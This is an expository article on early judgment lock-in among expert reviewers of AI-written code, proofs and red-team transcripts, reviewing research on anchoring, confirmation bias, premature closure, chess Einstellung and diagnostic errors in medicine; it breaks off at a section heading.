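# Early judgment lock-in among expert reviewers of AI outputs

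## What early lock-in means and how to tell it from justified confidence

Early judgment lock-in happens when a reviewer settles on a conclusion before seeing all the evidence and then holds it more firmly than the rest of the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied parts of this process since at least the 1950s, mostly with students, mock jurors, doctors and auditors. It now matters in practice to programmers who review AI-written code, mathematicians who referee AI proofs, and testers who read records of attempts to make a model misbehave. These reviewers are chosen for their expertise, which makes a quick opinion more likely to be right but may also make it harder to shift when it is wrong.

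A programmer who has spent fifteen years on billing systems is reviewing a patch of four functions from a coding model. The first function converts currencies, and it is good because it rounds correctly and handles missing values. If asked at this point, she would approve the patch. That is her first verdict, the conclusion a reviewer would give if someone stopped the review early. The third function splits a refund across several invoices, and its test fails when one invoice has a value of zero. The patch may be unsound, the test may be wrong, or the billing system may never issue a zero invoice.

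Her review raises the questions of whether experts reach a first verdict sooner than other people and whether they then revise it less than they should. Either can happen without the other, since one reviewer can decide in thirty seconds and change her mind at the first failing test, while another reads for an hour and then refuses to reconsider. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) sets out an older theory of the need for closure, which makes nearly the same distinction between urgency, the inclination to reach a conclusion as soon as possible, and permanence, the inclination to keep it. The theory attributes both to a desire for definite knowledge. Expertise would be a different cause, since an expert may decide early simply because she recognises the code, and there is nothing wrong with that.

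### Four terms that writers often merge

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard definition of anchoring in 1974. As *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) restates it, people who estimate by adjusting an initial value typically adjust too little. This can happen even when the initial value is worthless as evidence. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) retells the famous demonstration, in which a rigged wheel stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%.

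The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work, which is closer to the programmer's case. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and the median answer was 2,250. For another group, given the same numbers in ascending order, it was 512. The correct product is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result too little. Suppose the programmer puts the chance of a serious bug at 5% after the first function and raises it to 15% after the failing test, while a colleague who saw everything together would say 40%. She is anchoring, because she adjusted her estimate in the right direction but not far enough.

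Confirmation bias, as Nickerson (1998) uses the term in *Confirmation Bias*, means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds, usually without noticing and often with no personal stake in the answer. In one task he reviews, people are told that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a secret rule and propose other triplets to find out what it is. Many guess "successive even numbers" and propose only more successive even numbers. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", every triplet they propose fits it, so they never learn that their guess is wrong. The programmer does the same when she responds to the failing test by running six ordinary refunds, all of which she expects to pass. She also shows confirmation bias if she decides that the test must be faulty but would never have suspected a passing test of the same fault.

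Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, describe premature closure, a clinical term, as accepting a diagnosis early and then cutting short the consideration of alternatives. In the patch review, the programmer skims the third and fourth functions, or approves the patch without running the tests. The failing case doesn't affect her judgment because she never properly examines it. Al Essa and colleagues object to calling premature closure a bias. They argue that it results from a doctor's confidence in an early hypothesis, and they blame the misleading information that produced the hypothesis.

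A primacy effect is a pattern in results in which the same evidence counts for more when it comes first. The programmer's judgment shows one if she would have rejected the identical patch had the refund function been at the top. We can infer little about the cause from the pattern alone. As Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) point out, several mechanisms may contribute to any primacy effect, and anchoring is only the best known of those that involve memory.

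Writers often use these terms interchangeably. A patient-safety primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists "anchoring heuristic (premature closure)" as a single entry. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer who skips the third function needs a reason to open it, while one who opens it and explains the failure away needs a different remedy. Even careful measurement can fail to distinguish the two. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter reading time is consistent with premature closure, but also with a reader who hurries through looking only for support.

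### Why a low switch rate proves nothing by itself

Researchers can look for lock-in by showing people contrary evidence and measuring the switch rate, which is the share who change their verdict. If experts switch less often than novices, they may be stubborn, or they may have been right more often to begin with. Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning, has emphasized the second possibility in the case of doctors.

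Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows how large the effect can be. In the form that Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the verdict is right, divided by its probability if the verdict is wrong. If experts' first verdicts on patches like this one are right 90% of the time and novices' 60%, their odds of being right are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Suppose both then see a failing test that is four times as likely if their verdict is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is one quarter. The expert's odds fall to 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, or about a 69% chance of being right, and the novice's fall to 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, or about 27%.

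So the expert should keep her verdict and the novice should drop his. If all reviewers in this situation were perfectly rational, a study would find that 0% of experts and 100% of novices switched, even though no one was locked in. The expert shows justified persistence, which means she keeps her first verdict because it is still the most probable one after she has counted the new evidence. She should switch only if the evidence is more than nine times as likely under the opposite verdict as under her own, while the novice should switch if it is more than one and a half times as likely.

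An expert can keep her verdict and still be locked in. The first failing test should make her much less confident, so she is locked in if she still feels 90% sure. Counting changed verdicts would miss this. To show the harm it causes later, the table adds a second failing test, independent of the first and equally strong, and two experts who go wrong in different ways.

| Reviewer | Confidence at first verdict | After one failing test | After two |
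|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, updates correctly | 60% | 27% | 9% |
| Expert, updates correctly | 90% | 69% | 36% |
| Expert who underweights evidence | 90% | 77% | 58% |
| Expert who overrates her own accuracy | 99% | 96% | 86% |

After two failures a rational expert changes her verdict, and the last two experts in the table do not.

The expert who underweights evidence updates at the average rates Benjamin calculated from laboratory studies in which people revise their beliefs after each signal. In effect, participants raised the likelihood ratio to the power 0.53 and their previous odds to the power 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. In several of these studies, a third to a half of participants did not change their beliefs at all after a new signal. Updating too little is therefore common in people with no special expertise, so finding it in experts does not by itself show an effect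 of expertise. It is also different from confirmation bias. Benjamin uses his own narrower term, prior-biased inference, when people give less weight to evidence against their beliefs than to evidence for them.

The overconfident expert follows Bayes' rule perfectly but starts from the wrong place, because she thinks she is right 99 times in 100 when her record is 90. Nickerson cites studies that found physicians, psychologists and engineers overconfident in their own fields. Weather forecasters do much better, which he says is usually attributed to the constant, immediate feedback they get on their forecasts. A code reviewer who seldom hears which of her approved patches broke in production doesn't get that kind of feedback.

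### What the verdict is about, and which way it went

The programmer can become locked in to her verdict on this patch or to her verdict on the model that wrote it. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the model is a strong one that writes sound patches 90% of the time, rather than a weak one that does so 60% of the time. A bad patch is four times as likely from the weak model (40% against 10%), so one proven bug should again lower her confidence to 69%. A sound patch is only one and a half times as likely from the strong model, so she would need three or four in a row to make up for a single bad one. A reviewer who dismisses the bug as a one-off and remains as confident in the model as before is locked in about the model, even if she rejected the faulty patch promptly.

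A reviewer's belief about an AI system also sets her starting odds that its next answer is right. A source label, which states who or what produced the work, can therefore change a review before it begins, and following an AI's answer is not automatically an error. Collins uses this point to criticize a 2022 experiment that told participants an AI was 85% accurate, gave them a much less accurate one, and described their resulting deference as anchoring bias. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time alone, and who believes the 85% figure, should give the AI about a 79% chance of being right when the two disagree, if their errors are independent. Collins argues that a charge of bias needs a model of what the person had been told. For an expert who has learned from long experience to trust or distrust a system, the model needs to include that experience.

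Lock-in includes both wrong early acceptances, where the programmer approves the patch on the strength of its first function and the bug ships, and wrong early rejections, where she sees a clumsy opening, decides the model's work is bad, and discards a sound patch. One error may be worse than the other, which changes how sure she needs to be. The calculation above assumed they were equally bad, so any probability above 50% was enough. If shipping a bug is three times as bad as rejecting a good patch, she should approve only when she is more than 75% sure the patch is good, so a fall from 90% to 69% means she should withdraw her approval. If she had instead started out 90% sure the patch was bad and then met equally strong evidence in its favour, she should still reject it after the same fall. Researchers who pool acceptances and rejections can therefore mistake ordinary caution for lock-in.

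### The order test

Most of these difficulties come from not knowing what a given reviewer ought to believe. An order test avoids them because nobody has to work out the right answer. The experimenter randomly divides reviewers into two groups, gives both the same evidence in different orders, and compares their final verdicts. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in skill and starting beliefs. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order, so if the final verdicts differ, the order caused the difference.

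Nickerson describes an early example in which participants watched 60 draws of coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was exactly balanced by the end. Participants still leaned toward the urn that the first 30 had favoured.

A similar test to the order test compares people who get the evidence in stages with a control group who see it all at once, or who never see the misleading part. Nickerson's review also describes an experiment of this kind, in which people saw a badly blurred picture that was sharpened step by step. Those who had guessed wrongly early on kept their guess even when the picture was clear enough for newcomers to recognise it. The newcomers' answers give a standard for judging whether people changed their minds enough, which a switch rate alone does not. For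 example, in the peer-review trial by Liu and colleagues, only 28% of reviewers changed their overall score after a correction, yet the revised scores matched those of a control group who had seen the correct paper from the start.

The order test has limits. Most studies compare one order with its reverse, and Benjamin notes that this can show only which is stronger, the primacy effect or the recency effect, in which the latest evidence counts for more. If the two are equally strong, they cancel out and the groups agree. The test needs mixed evidence, because according to the belief-adjustment model that *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) draws on, order should make no difference when every item points the same way. The test also cannot detect a lean that both groups share. If every patch is labeled "AI-generated" at the top, shuffling the functions below will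 not reveal the label's effect.

When the experimenter asks for a verdict can also affect it. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people prosecution and defence evidence from a criminal case in one order or the other. Those who judged after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and at 48% when it came first, a recency effect. Those who judged only after each complete set of evidence showed no reliable order effect. This complicates research on lock-in, because the experimenter needs to know the first verdict, but asking for it may change later judgments. A sensible design therefore includes some reviewers who are asked only for a final verdict.

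Experimenters can learn how expertise matters only by testing both experts and novices and comparing the size of the effect. Few have done this, but Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts did so with ambiguous tax questions in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*. The order of information swayed experienced professionals but not inexperienced ones, while the client's preference swayed only the inexperienced. So expertise can protect people against one influence and expose them to another, and a general claim that experts are more biased, or less, is probably too crude to test.

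To identify early lock-in and distinguish it from justified confidence, a study has to record four things. Time to first verdict shows whether experts decide sooner. Attention after that point, such as which functions a reviewer opens and for how long, helps to separate reviewers who stopped looking from those who looked and were not persuaded. The switch rate has to be interpreted alongside the reviewers' actual accuracy. The most important measure is the final verdict compared with that of a control group who saw everything at once. An order test alone can miss premature closure in ordinary work, because it usually shows everyone all the evidence, whereas a reviewer in ordinary work can leave a function unopened.

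### How the evidence arrives in code, proofs and transcripts

Code usually reaches a reviewer as a diff, which lists the changed lines file by file, often in alphabetical order rather than by risk. The reviewer can jump between files, run the tests, and read comments from colleagues or an AI reviewer. Two people reviewing the same patch may therefore see the evidence in different orders, and an early verdict can influence what each of them opens next.

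A proof is more rigid because its later steps depend on earlier ones. The evidence is also lopsided, since one gap that nobody can fill invalidates the proof even if the hundred steps before it are correct. If a proof-checking program such as Lean has accepted a formal version, the referee has evidence separate from the text and mostly needs to check that the formal statement is the theorem the author meant.

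In a red-team transcript, the record of a conversation in which a tester tries to make a model behave badly, the model may refuse four times and comply on the fifth attempt. A reader who decides "safe" after the second refusal has decided before seeing the model comply. An experimenter can often reorder the functions in a diff without changing the program, but shuffling the turns of a conversation makes it incoherent. An order test on transcripts therefore has to reorder whole transcripts or move the material around them, such as a summary or another rater's label.

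## How fast experts form a first view, and where they look afterwards

Psychologists have timed experts' first views most closely in chess and radiology. An expert can see all the evidence in a chess position or an X-ray at once, unlike in a diff or a proof, so the order of the material can't explain why the expert overlooks something.

Chess experts form a first view quickly. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 34 players. Experts took 0.4 seconds on average to look at the corner of the board where a familiar attack seemed possible, and novices took 0.7. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class, and the stronger players judged them better.

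### A good chess move that hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins had people solve problems about measuring out water with jugs. After five problems that could all be solved by the same long method, over 80% kept using it on problems with a much shorter solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect (after the German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from noticing a better one.

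In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether the effect also occurs in people with years of expertise. They showed players a chess position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every young player learns, in which White gives up the queen so that an enemy piece blocks the king's escape square. The other was a less familiar three-move mate. The experimenters asked for the shortest win, set no time limit and had the players think aloud. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. A group of weaker players saw only this second version. Chess ratings have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

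| Players | Mean rating | Found the three-move mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not needed |
| 6 international masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A | 1895 | – | 63% |
| 8 class B | 1677 | – | 13% |
| 8 class C | 1506 | – | 0% |

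Stronger players were less likely to get stuck on their first idea, as the third column shows. This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge made experts rigid. Knowing less didn't help either, since every player below candidate master who tried the first version also failed.

The lower rows show how much the familiar idea hurt performance. International masters who could see the smothered mate did about as well as class A players who couldn't, masters about as well as class B players, and candidate masters as badly as class C players. In each case, performance fell by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player rated that far below an opponent almost never wins. The strongest players may therefore have overcome the familiar idea because they were skilled enough to absorb the drop, rather than because the idea affected them less. The groups are small, but a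 second experiment, with four other hard positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move, showed a drop of similar size.

In the second experiment, some strong players saw the best move at once in three of the positions. Excluding those cases, grandmasters and international masters went on to find the better move in these positions in 11 of 12 attempts, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32. The best players were therefore better at getting past a first idea, as well as more likely to start with a good one.

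Experts can also keep rejecting an idea after the rejection stops being correct. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one line of play correctly rejected a standard plan because a bishop stood on the wrong square. In the next position the bishop was still there, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and nobody else did. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it.

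Other experts underestimated how strong the trap was. Bilalić and his co-authors showed both mates in the original position to twelve strong players, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. The true figures were 18% and 0%.

### Looking for alternatives in the wrong place

Effort doesn't explain why some players in the smothered-mate experiment found the shorter solution and others didn't. All of them said they were looking for one. The players who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds, which looks like premature closure, but the grandmasters needed only seven seconds to succeed.

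In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eyes of candidate masters studying a chess position. Some saw a version with two mates, a smothered mate and a shorter one. None of them found the shorter mate. They reported searching for it, but their gaze stayed mostly on the squares of the smothered mate. This group had only five members, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, an account by two of the researchers. When one player was told afterwards that the shorter mate had been there, he or she replied, "It is a different problem; it must be." Players who saw a version without the smothered mate at first divided their gaze evenly, then settled on the squares that mattered for the shorter mate.

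The first idea still slowed chess players down after the experimenters had removed it as a solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the three-move mate once it was the only one left, while equally strong players who came to that position fresh took 37 seconds. The researchers suspect that confirmation bias in general arises because first ideas steer attention in the same way, though a study of a few chess players can't establish that.

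Sheridan and Reingold's experiment supports the finding about attention but complicates the one about skill. Its experts, whose average rating of 2223 on the Canadian scale was well below grandmaster, did no better than novices at avoiding a familiar move that was good but not the best. In each group, 8 of 17 players chose it. Those players, experts and novices alike, kept looking at its corner of the board, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere.

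In the next three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, and most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives the player feedback that something is wrong, whereas a merely good move does not. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it sets one position against three, always in the same order. Sheridan and Reingold also warn that time spent looking at a region doesn't prove that someone is stuck on it. Experts who had found the best move often glanced back at the familiar corner to plan how the move would affect the pieces there.

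### Half a second with an X-ray

Radiologists often have a hunch about an image before they have found anything in it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested these hunches by showing 49 breast specialists each mammogram for half a second and asking them to rate how likely it was to be abnormal. The researchers left out the more obvious cancers.

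They scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from mere readiness to call things abnormal:

d′ = z(share of abnormal images flagged) − z(share of normal images flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The specialists scored about 1, which means about 69% correct for a reader who makes both kinds of error equally often.

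A hunch of this quality deserves very little confidence. *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), an article in the hospital newsletter BWH Bulletin, reports that the radiologists picked out about 75% of abnormal mammograms. With a d′ of 1, they would also have flagged about 37% of normal ones, making them about twice as likely to flag an abnormal mammogram as a normal one. Evans and colleagues put the share of screened women with breast cancer at about 0.3%, so a bad feeling about an image should raise the probability of cancer to about 0.6%.

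The specialists also couldn't locate the abnormality. When asked to click on it, they hit it at most 21% of the time, compared with 18% for random clicks. Yet they identified abnormal cases better than chance even when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no lesion. They seem to have picked up something in the overall texture of the tissue. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, studied 23 radiologists and found the same kind of response to mammograms taken before any sign of cancer was visible.

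Studies of chest X-rays found similar results. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) showed X-rays for 0.2 or 0.5 seconds to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. The radiologists did better than chance and the students did not, so the skill is evidently learned. How much observers miss at a glance depends on the lesion. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) found that four observers detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones in a quarter of a second, compared with 98% and 74% with unlimited time.

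Radiologists read mammograms more accurately with free viewing than after a glimpse, and most of that improvement probably comes from searching the image. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which d′ rose from about 1 after a glimpse to 1.9 with free viewing, or from about 69% to 83% correct for an unbiased reader. In the paper's own experiment, 11 radiologists could look for as long as they liked but were told to go by their first impression and not to search. They did no better overall than 16 who had half a second. The point isn't settled, because the two groups saw somewhat different sets of images, and Bilalić's radiologists did do better on chest films with an extra 0.3 seconds.

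First impressions are also unstable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* describes how 39 radiologists gave their impressions of the same images on two occasions, after seeing each image for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough between the two occasions to meet the study's minimum standard of reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

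None of these experiments shows whether a radiologist abandons a wrong first impression during a full reading. The closest evidence is that radiologists are more likely to miss a second abnormality after finding one, an effect they call satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold think the first finding may draw attention to similar features, as the smothered mate did, but the cause is disputed.

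### Whether fast diagnoses are worse

In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) found that faster diagnoses were also more accurate, even after allowing for how much each doctor knew. The doctors diagnosed simulated cases straight after a Canadian qualifying examination. The study tested the view, held by many writers on medical error, that fast, intuitive thinking is to blame.

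This doesn't show that hurrying is harmless, because easy cases can be both quicker to diagnose and more often diagnosed correctly. A doctor might recognise a textbook case of shingles in seconds and get it right, then take much longer over an odd rash and get it wrong. Her faster diagnoses would be more accurate even if rushing made her more likely to misdiagnose the odd rash. *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a critical commentary on this research, also links ease and accuracy to how characteristic the symptoms are, and adds that most clinical decisions don't depend on very short response times. Pat Croskerry, an emergency doctor who studies how colleagues cling to a first diagnosis, wrote to the journal urging caution about the work of Sherbino and colleagues, according to The Walrus' *How Much of a Doctor’s Diagnosis Is Gut Feeling?*.

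*Blink or think* used a larger set of records, keystroke data from 500 residents who took the 2010 American board examination in internal medicine, and found a "complex" relationship between time and accuracy. The residents changed their answers on 12% of the 80 diagnosis questions, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as one from right to wrong. Further reflection seemed to help most on complex cases.

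So residents who had second thoughts were right, on average, to change their answers, though they may also have been right to keep the others. They received no new evidence between their first and last answers, so we can't tell from the figures how they would have responded to any.

If the programmer approves the refund patch quickly, that mostly means the code looked ordinary to her. If it is ordinary, she is probably right. But she can't tell from her speed whether this is an unusual patch that only resembles the ones she knows.

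### From seconds to days

The chess trap depends on a first idea that works: the smothered mate does win, so nothing makes the player look further. A reviewer is in the same situation with a patch that passes its tests, or a proof whose gap is hidden by a plausible sentence. A patch that crashes is more like the blunder. If Sheridan and Reingold are right about feedback, reviewers of AI work should be most at risk when the output is good enough that nothing seems wrong. Running more tests or checking a proof in Lean should then help by producing failures that reviewers can't easily overlook.

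The candidate masters' reports were sincere but mistaken, so reviewers who are asked whether they considered alternatives may also answer sincerely and be wrong. This is a good reason to track programmers' eye movements, as some researchers now do.

The grandmasters' success offers only limited reassurance about expert reviewers. The grandmasters were more than five standard deviations above the average rated player, and they developed their skill in a game where players learn promptly when they have lost. A senior engineer or a competent referee is probably more like the masters and candidate masters, who missed the shorter mate even though they knew it.

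Of these findings, the radiologist's half-second impression applies least well to reviewing AI-written proofs. Nobody can take in a forty-page proof at a glance, so a referee's first view has to come from the abstract, the notation or the general strategy. A language model trained on good mathematical writing can also give a false proof the same polish as a true one, a problem with no close equivalent in images of breast tissue. An early impression based on polish may therefore be even weaker evidence than the radiologist's, which had a likelihood ratio of 2.

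Having more time could weaken or strengthen lock-in. The chess players gave up within seconds, while a referee can put the proof down, try an example and come back next week with a fresh eye. But a code reviewer can leave a file unopened, whereas the chess players could always see the squares they neglected.

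## Doctors given a misleading clue early in a case

Doctors usually learn a patient's history first, then the findings of the physical examination, then the test results. Researchers can therefore test whether order matters by putting the same misleading clue at the beginning or the end of a case.

Al Essa and colleagues asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases that began with a distracting finding, a fact about the patient that suggests the wrong disease. Four others had it at the end, and four left it out. One patient was a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in his upper abdomen, and the distracting finding was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. He actually had cirrhosis of the liver. His heavy drinking, the irregular surface of his liver and the spider-shaped blood vessels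 on his chest all pointed to cirrhosis. The researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error due to the distraction.

The students read the three parts of each case on separate screens while a computer recorded the time. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct answer scored 0.5.

| Position of the distracting finding | Average score | Errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
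|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 |

The cases were hard even without a distraction, and adding one early cut the average score by about 60%. Students also read the cases with an early distraction 11% faster. They sped up most in the physical examination, taking 0.41 seconds per word instead of 0.49. In the lawyer's case, that section contains the signs of liver disease. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure and believe they are the first to measure it directly.

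The evidence that the clue's position mattered is weaker than the table suggests. Scores for early and late clues did not differ significantly. The average reading time for cases with a late clue was exactly halfway between the averages for cases with an early clue and cases with none. It did not differ significantly from the average for cases without a clue, and the researchers report no test of it against the average for early clues, so we can't conclude that an early clue speeds up reading more than a late one does.

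The students may also have hurried partly because of their instructions, which asked them to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and to remember that "the first impression is often correct". A student who skimmed the examination after forming a first impression was partly following these instructions. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could have amplified the effect.

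### What the clue is worth as evidence

A past cancer makes a recurrence more likely. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, therefore objects that a computer applying Bayes' rule to these cases would also shift towards the distracting diagnosis. To the student, the distracting finding is one more fact about the patient, and changing a probability in response to a relevant fact is not a bias. Norman says he confirmed the point by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case.

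Suppose the rest of the lawyer's case favours cirrhosis over cancer by 6 to 1, and his old operation is four times as likely if he has cancer. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, so a well-informed doctor becomes less sure but still says cirrhosis. A student who recognises only some of the liver signs might start from odds of 2 to 1. The same clue changes the odds to 1 to 2, so the student says cancer. He has weighed the evidence correctly as he understands it, and would reach the same answer wherever the clue appeared.

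Norman's objection can explain much of the fall in accuracy when a case contains a distraction. It can't explain any difference between early and late clues, as he acknowledges, though he calls that difference small. It also doesn't explain the faster reading, because Bayes' rule concerns how to weigh evidence, not how long to spend on it. But faster reading isn't clearly irrational, since a busy doctor who already favors one answer has less to gain from reading on.

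Doctors sometimes change their estimate of a disease's probability when, under Bayes' rule, it should stay the same. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, gave 55 residents (doctors in specialist training) different versions of four cases. Some versions included extra findings that were typical of a disease but didn't distinguish it from the alternatives, such as a fever when every likely disease causes one. These findings nearly tripled the odds that a resident would diagnose the disease.

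A better test for bias is whether doctors weigh the same finding differently once they favour a diagnosis. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer ran this test with British family doctors in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2014). In their first experiment, 96 doctors read cases that opened with three findings strongly favouring one of two diagnoses, such as diabetes rather than depression in a tired patient. The doctors then rated how far each new finding supported each diagnosis. Another 43 doctors rated the same findings in a shuffled order, as if each came from a different patient, so that they could not come to favour one diagnosis.

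On an 11-point scale, doctors with a favourite rated new findings about 0.9 points lower as support for the rival diagnosis, but barely overrated the support for their favourite. The more likely they thought their favourite was, the more they distorted the next finding. The result held in a second experiment, in which 85 doctors rated the findings under both conditions, a month apart. Norman's objection doesn't apply because the researchers measured how much weight doctors gave later evidence, not how they responded to the opening clue. This is confirmation bias in the strict sense, though the effect was small.

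The distortion did not lock most of these doctors in to their early judgment. The last case they read opened with findings that favoured one diagnosis, followed by four neutral findings and then three that favoured its rival. The opening and closing findings were swapped for half of the doctors, so everyone eventually saw the same evidence. Across the two experiments, 34% of the 181 doctors ended up favouring the first diagnosis and 54% the second, while the rest thought them equally likely. If order had made no difference, the two should have drawn about equal support, so the doctors leaned towards the later evidence, a recency effect.

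They also estimated the probabilities after every finding, which can itself encourage recency, as Qiao and Lagnado found with mock jurors. That may not be the whole explanation. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) gave family doctors a case of sudden neurological symptoms in a patient who had once had lung cancer. The doctors thought a minor stroke less likely when they read about the cancer at the end of the case rather than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared whether they gave one estimate or several, and regardless of their experience.

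### A wrong diagnosis from another doctor

Misleading information can also come from a colleague. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had students and doctors in Switzerland examine a mannequin with a pulse and a voice, which simulated a man with chest pain who was having a heart attack. Some participants heard that his family doctor had called it a medical emergency. Others heard that the family doctor had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The second group got five minutes instead of four, so they had time to check the diagnosis.

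| Participants | Correct without a suggested diagnosis | Correct after the wrong diagnosis | Kept the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-year students | 48 of 52 (92%) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 31 of 52 (60%) |
| Physicians | 20 of 21 (95%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The suggestion lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy by 65 percentage points and the physicians' by 30. Both groups did almost equally well without it, so a difference in their ability to recognise a heart attack doesn't fully explain the gap. The physicians also handled the case more safely than their diagnostic accuracy alone would indicate. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either made the right diagnosis or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have prevented harm.

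The physicians were residents and fellows, typically eight to ten years out of medical school. Those who got the diagnosis wrong did not differ significantly in years of practice from those who got it right. But the misled group had only 23 people, so Meyer and colleagues could have detected only a very strong trend. They also stopped the physician part of the trial early because the effect was already clear, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate effects.

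Some of the deference was reasonable, since a family doctor's opinion is evidence. But 95% of the physicians recognised a heart attack when they heard no suggestion, so a quarter of them sticking with a diagnosis of embolism looks more like lock-in than careful weighing. The physicians who asked whether the pain spread to other parts of the body were much more likely to diagnose the case correctly.

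*Context and clinical reasoning*, a 2018 study, describes medical students who clung to a first diagnosis and discounted new findings. Earlier work with residents and experts did not find this pattern, a difference consistent with the comparison with students.

### When changing your mind is a mistake

Moving from student to doctor seems to help, but that doesn't show what happens over the rest of a career. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, compared 25 third-year students, 25 residents and 25 faculty members in internal medicine on four complex cases. The first four rounds of information pointed to a narrowing range of diseases, but from the fifth round the information conflicted with the earlier rounds.

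The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is surprising because the faculty members presumably knew far more medicine, but with only 25 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. At every level, the more accurate participants tended to list more possible diagnoses, ask for more rounds of information, and switch their leading diagnosis when the evidence turned against it.

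Krupat and colleagues designed their cases so that the early evidence was misleading. People who switch will naturally do better in such cases, so the results don't show that doctors should switch more readily in general.

In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) used a case where the early evidence was mostly sound. They showed 256 practising physicians a video of a patient with signs of coronary heart disease, along with some digestive and stress-related symptoms. The physicians gave a first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. The less experienced ones were more likely to change their minds.

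ALiEM, an education site for emergency doctors, reports that 66% of the more experienced physicians had the right diagnosis at the halfway point, compared with 55% of the less experienced. Less experienced physicians who had the right diagnosis were also more likely to abandon it. Physicians who had the wrong diagnosis switched to the right one about equally often in both groups.

So the experienced physicians' lower switch rate came from keeping correct diagnoses. Their persistence looks justified, and there is no sign that experience made wrong first diagnoses harder to give up. But every patient in the experiment had the same disease, so a physician who tends to overdiagnose heart disease would have looked just as skilled. Showing the same physicians patients whose chest pain had a harmless cause would have distinguished skill from that tendency.

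Eva and colleagues also found that physicians' certainty in their first impression did not predict whether they would change it. But in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their first diagnosis less often when they had been more certain of it. Overall, they changed it 48% of the time.

### Old doctors and expert doctors

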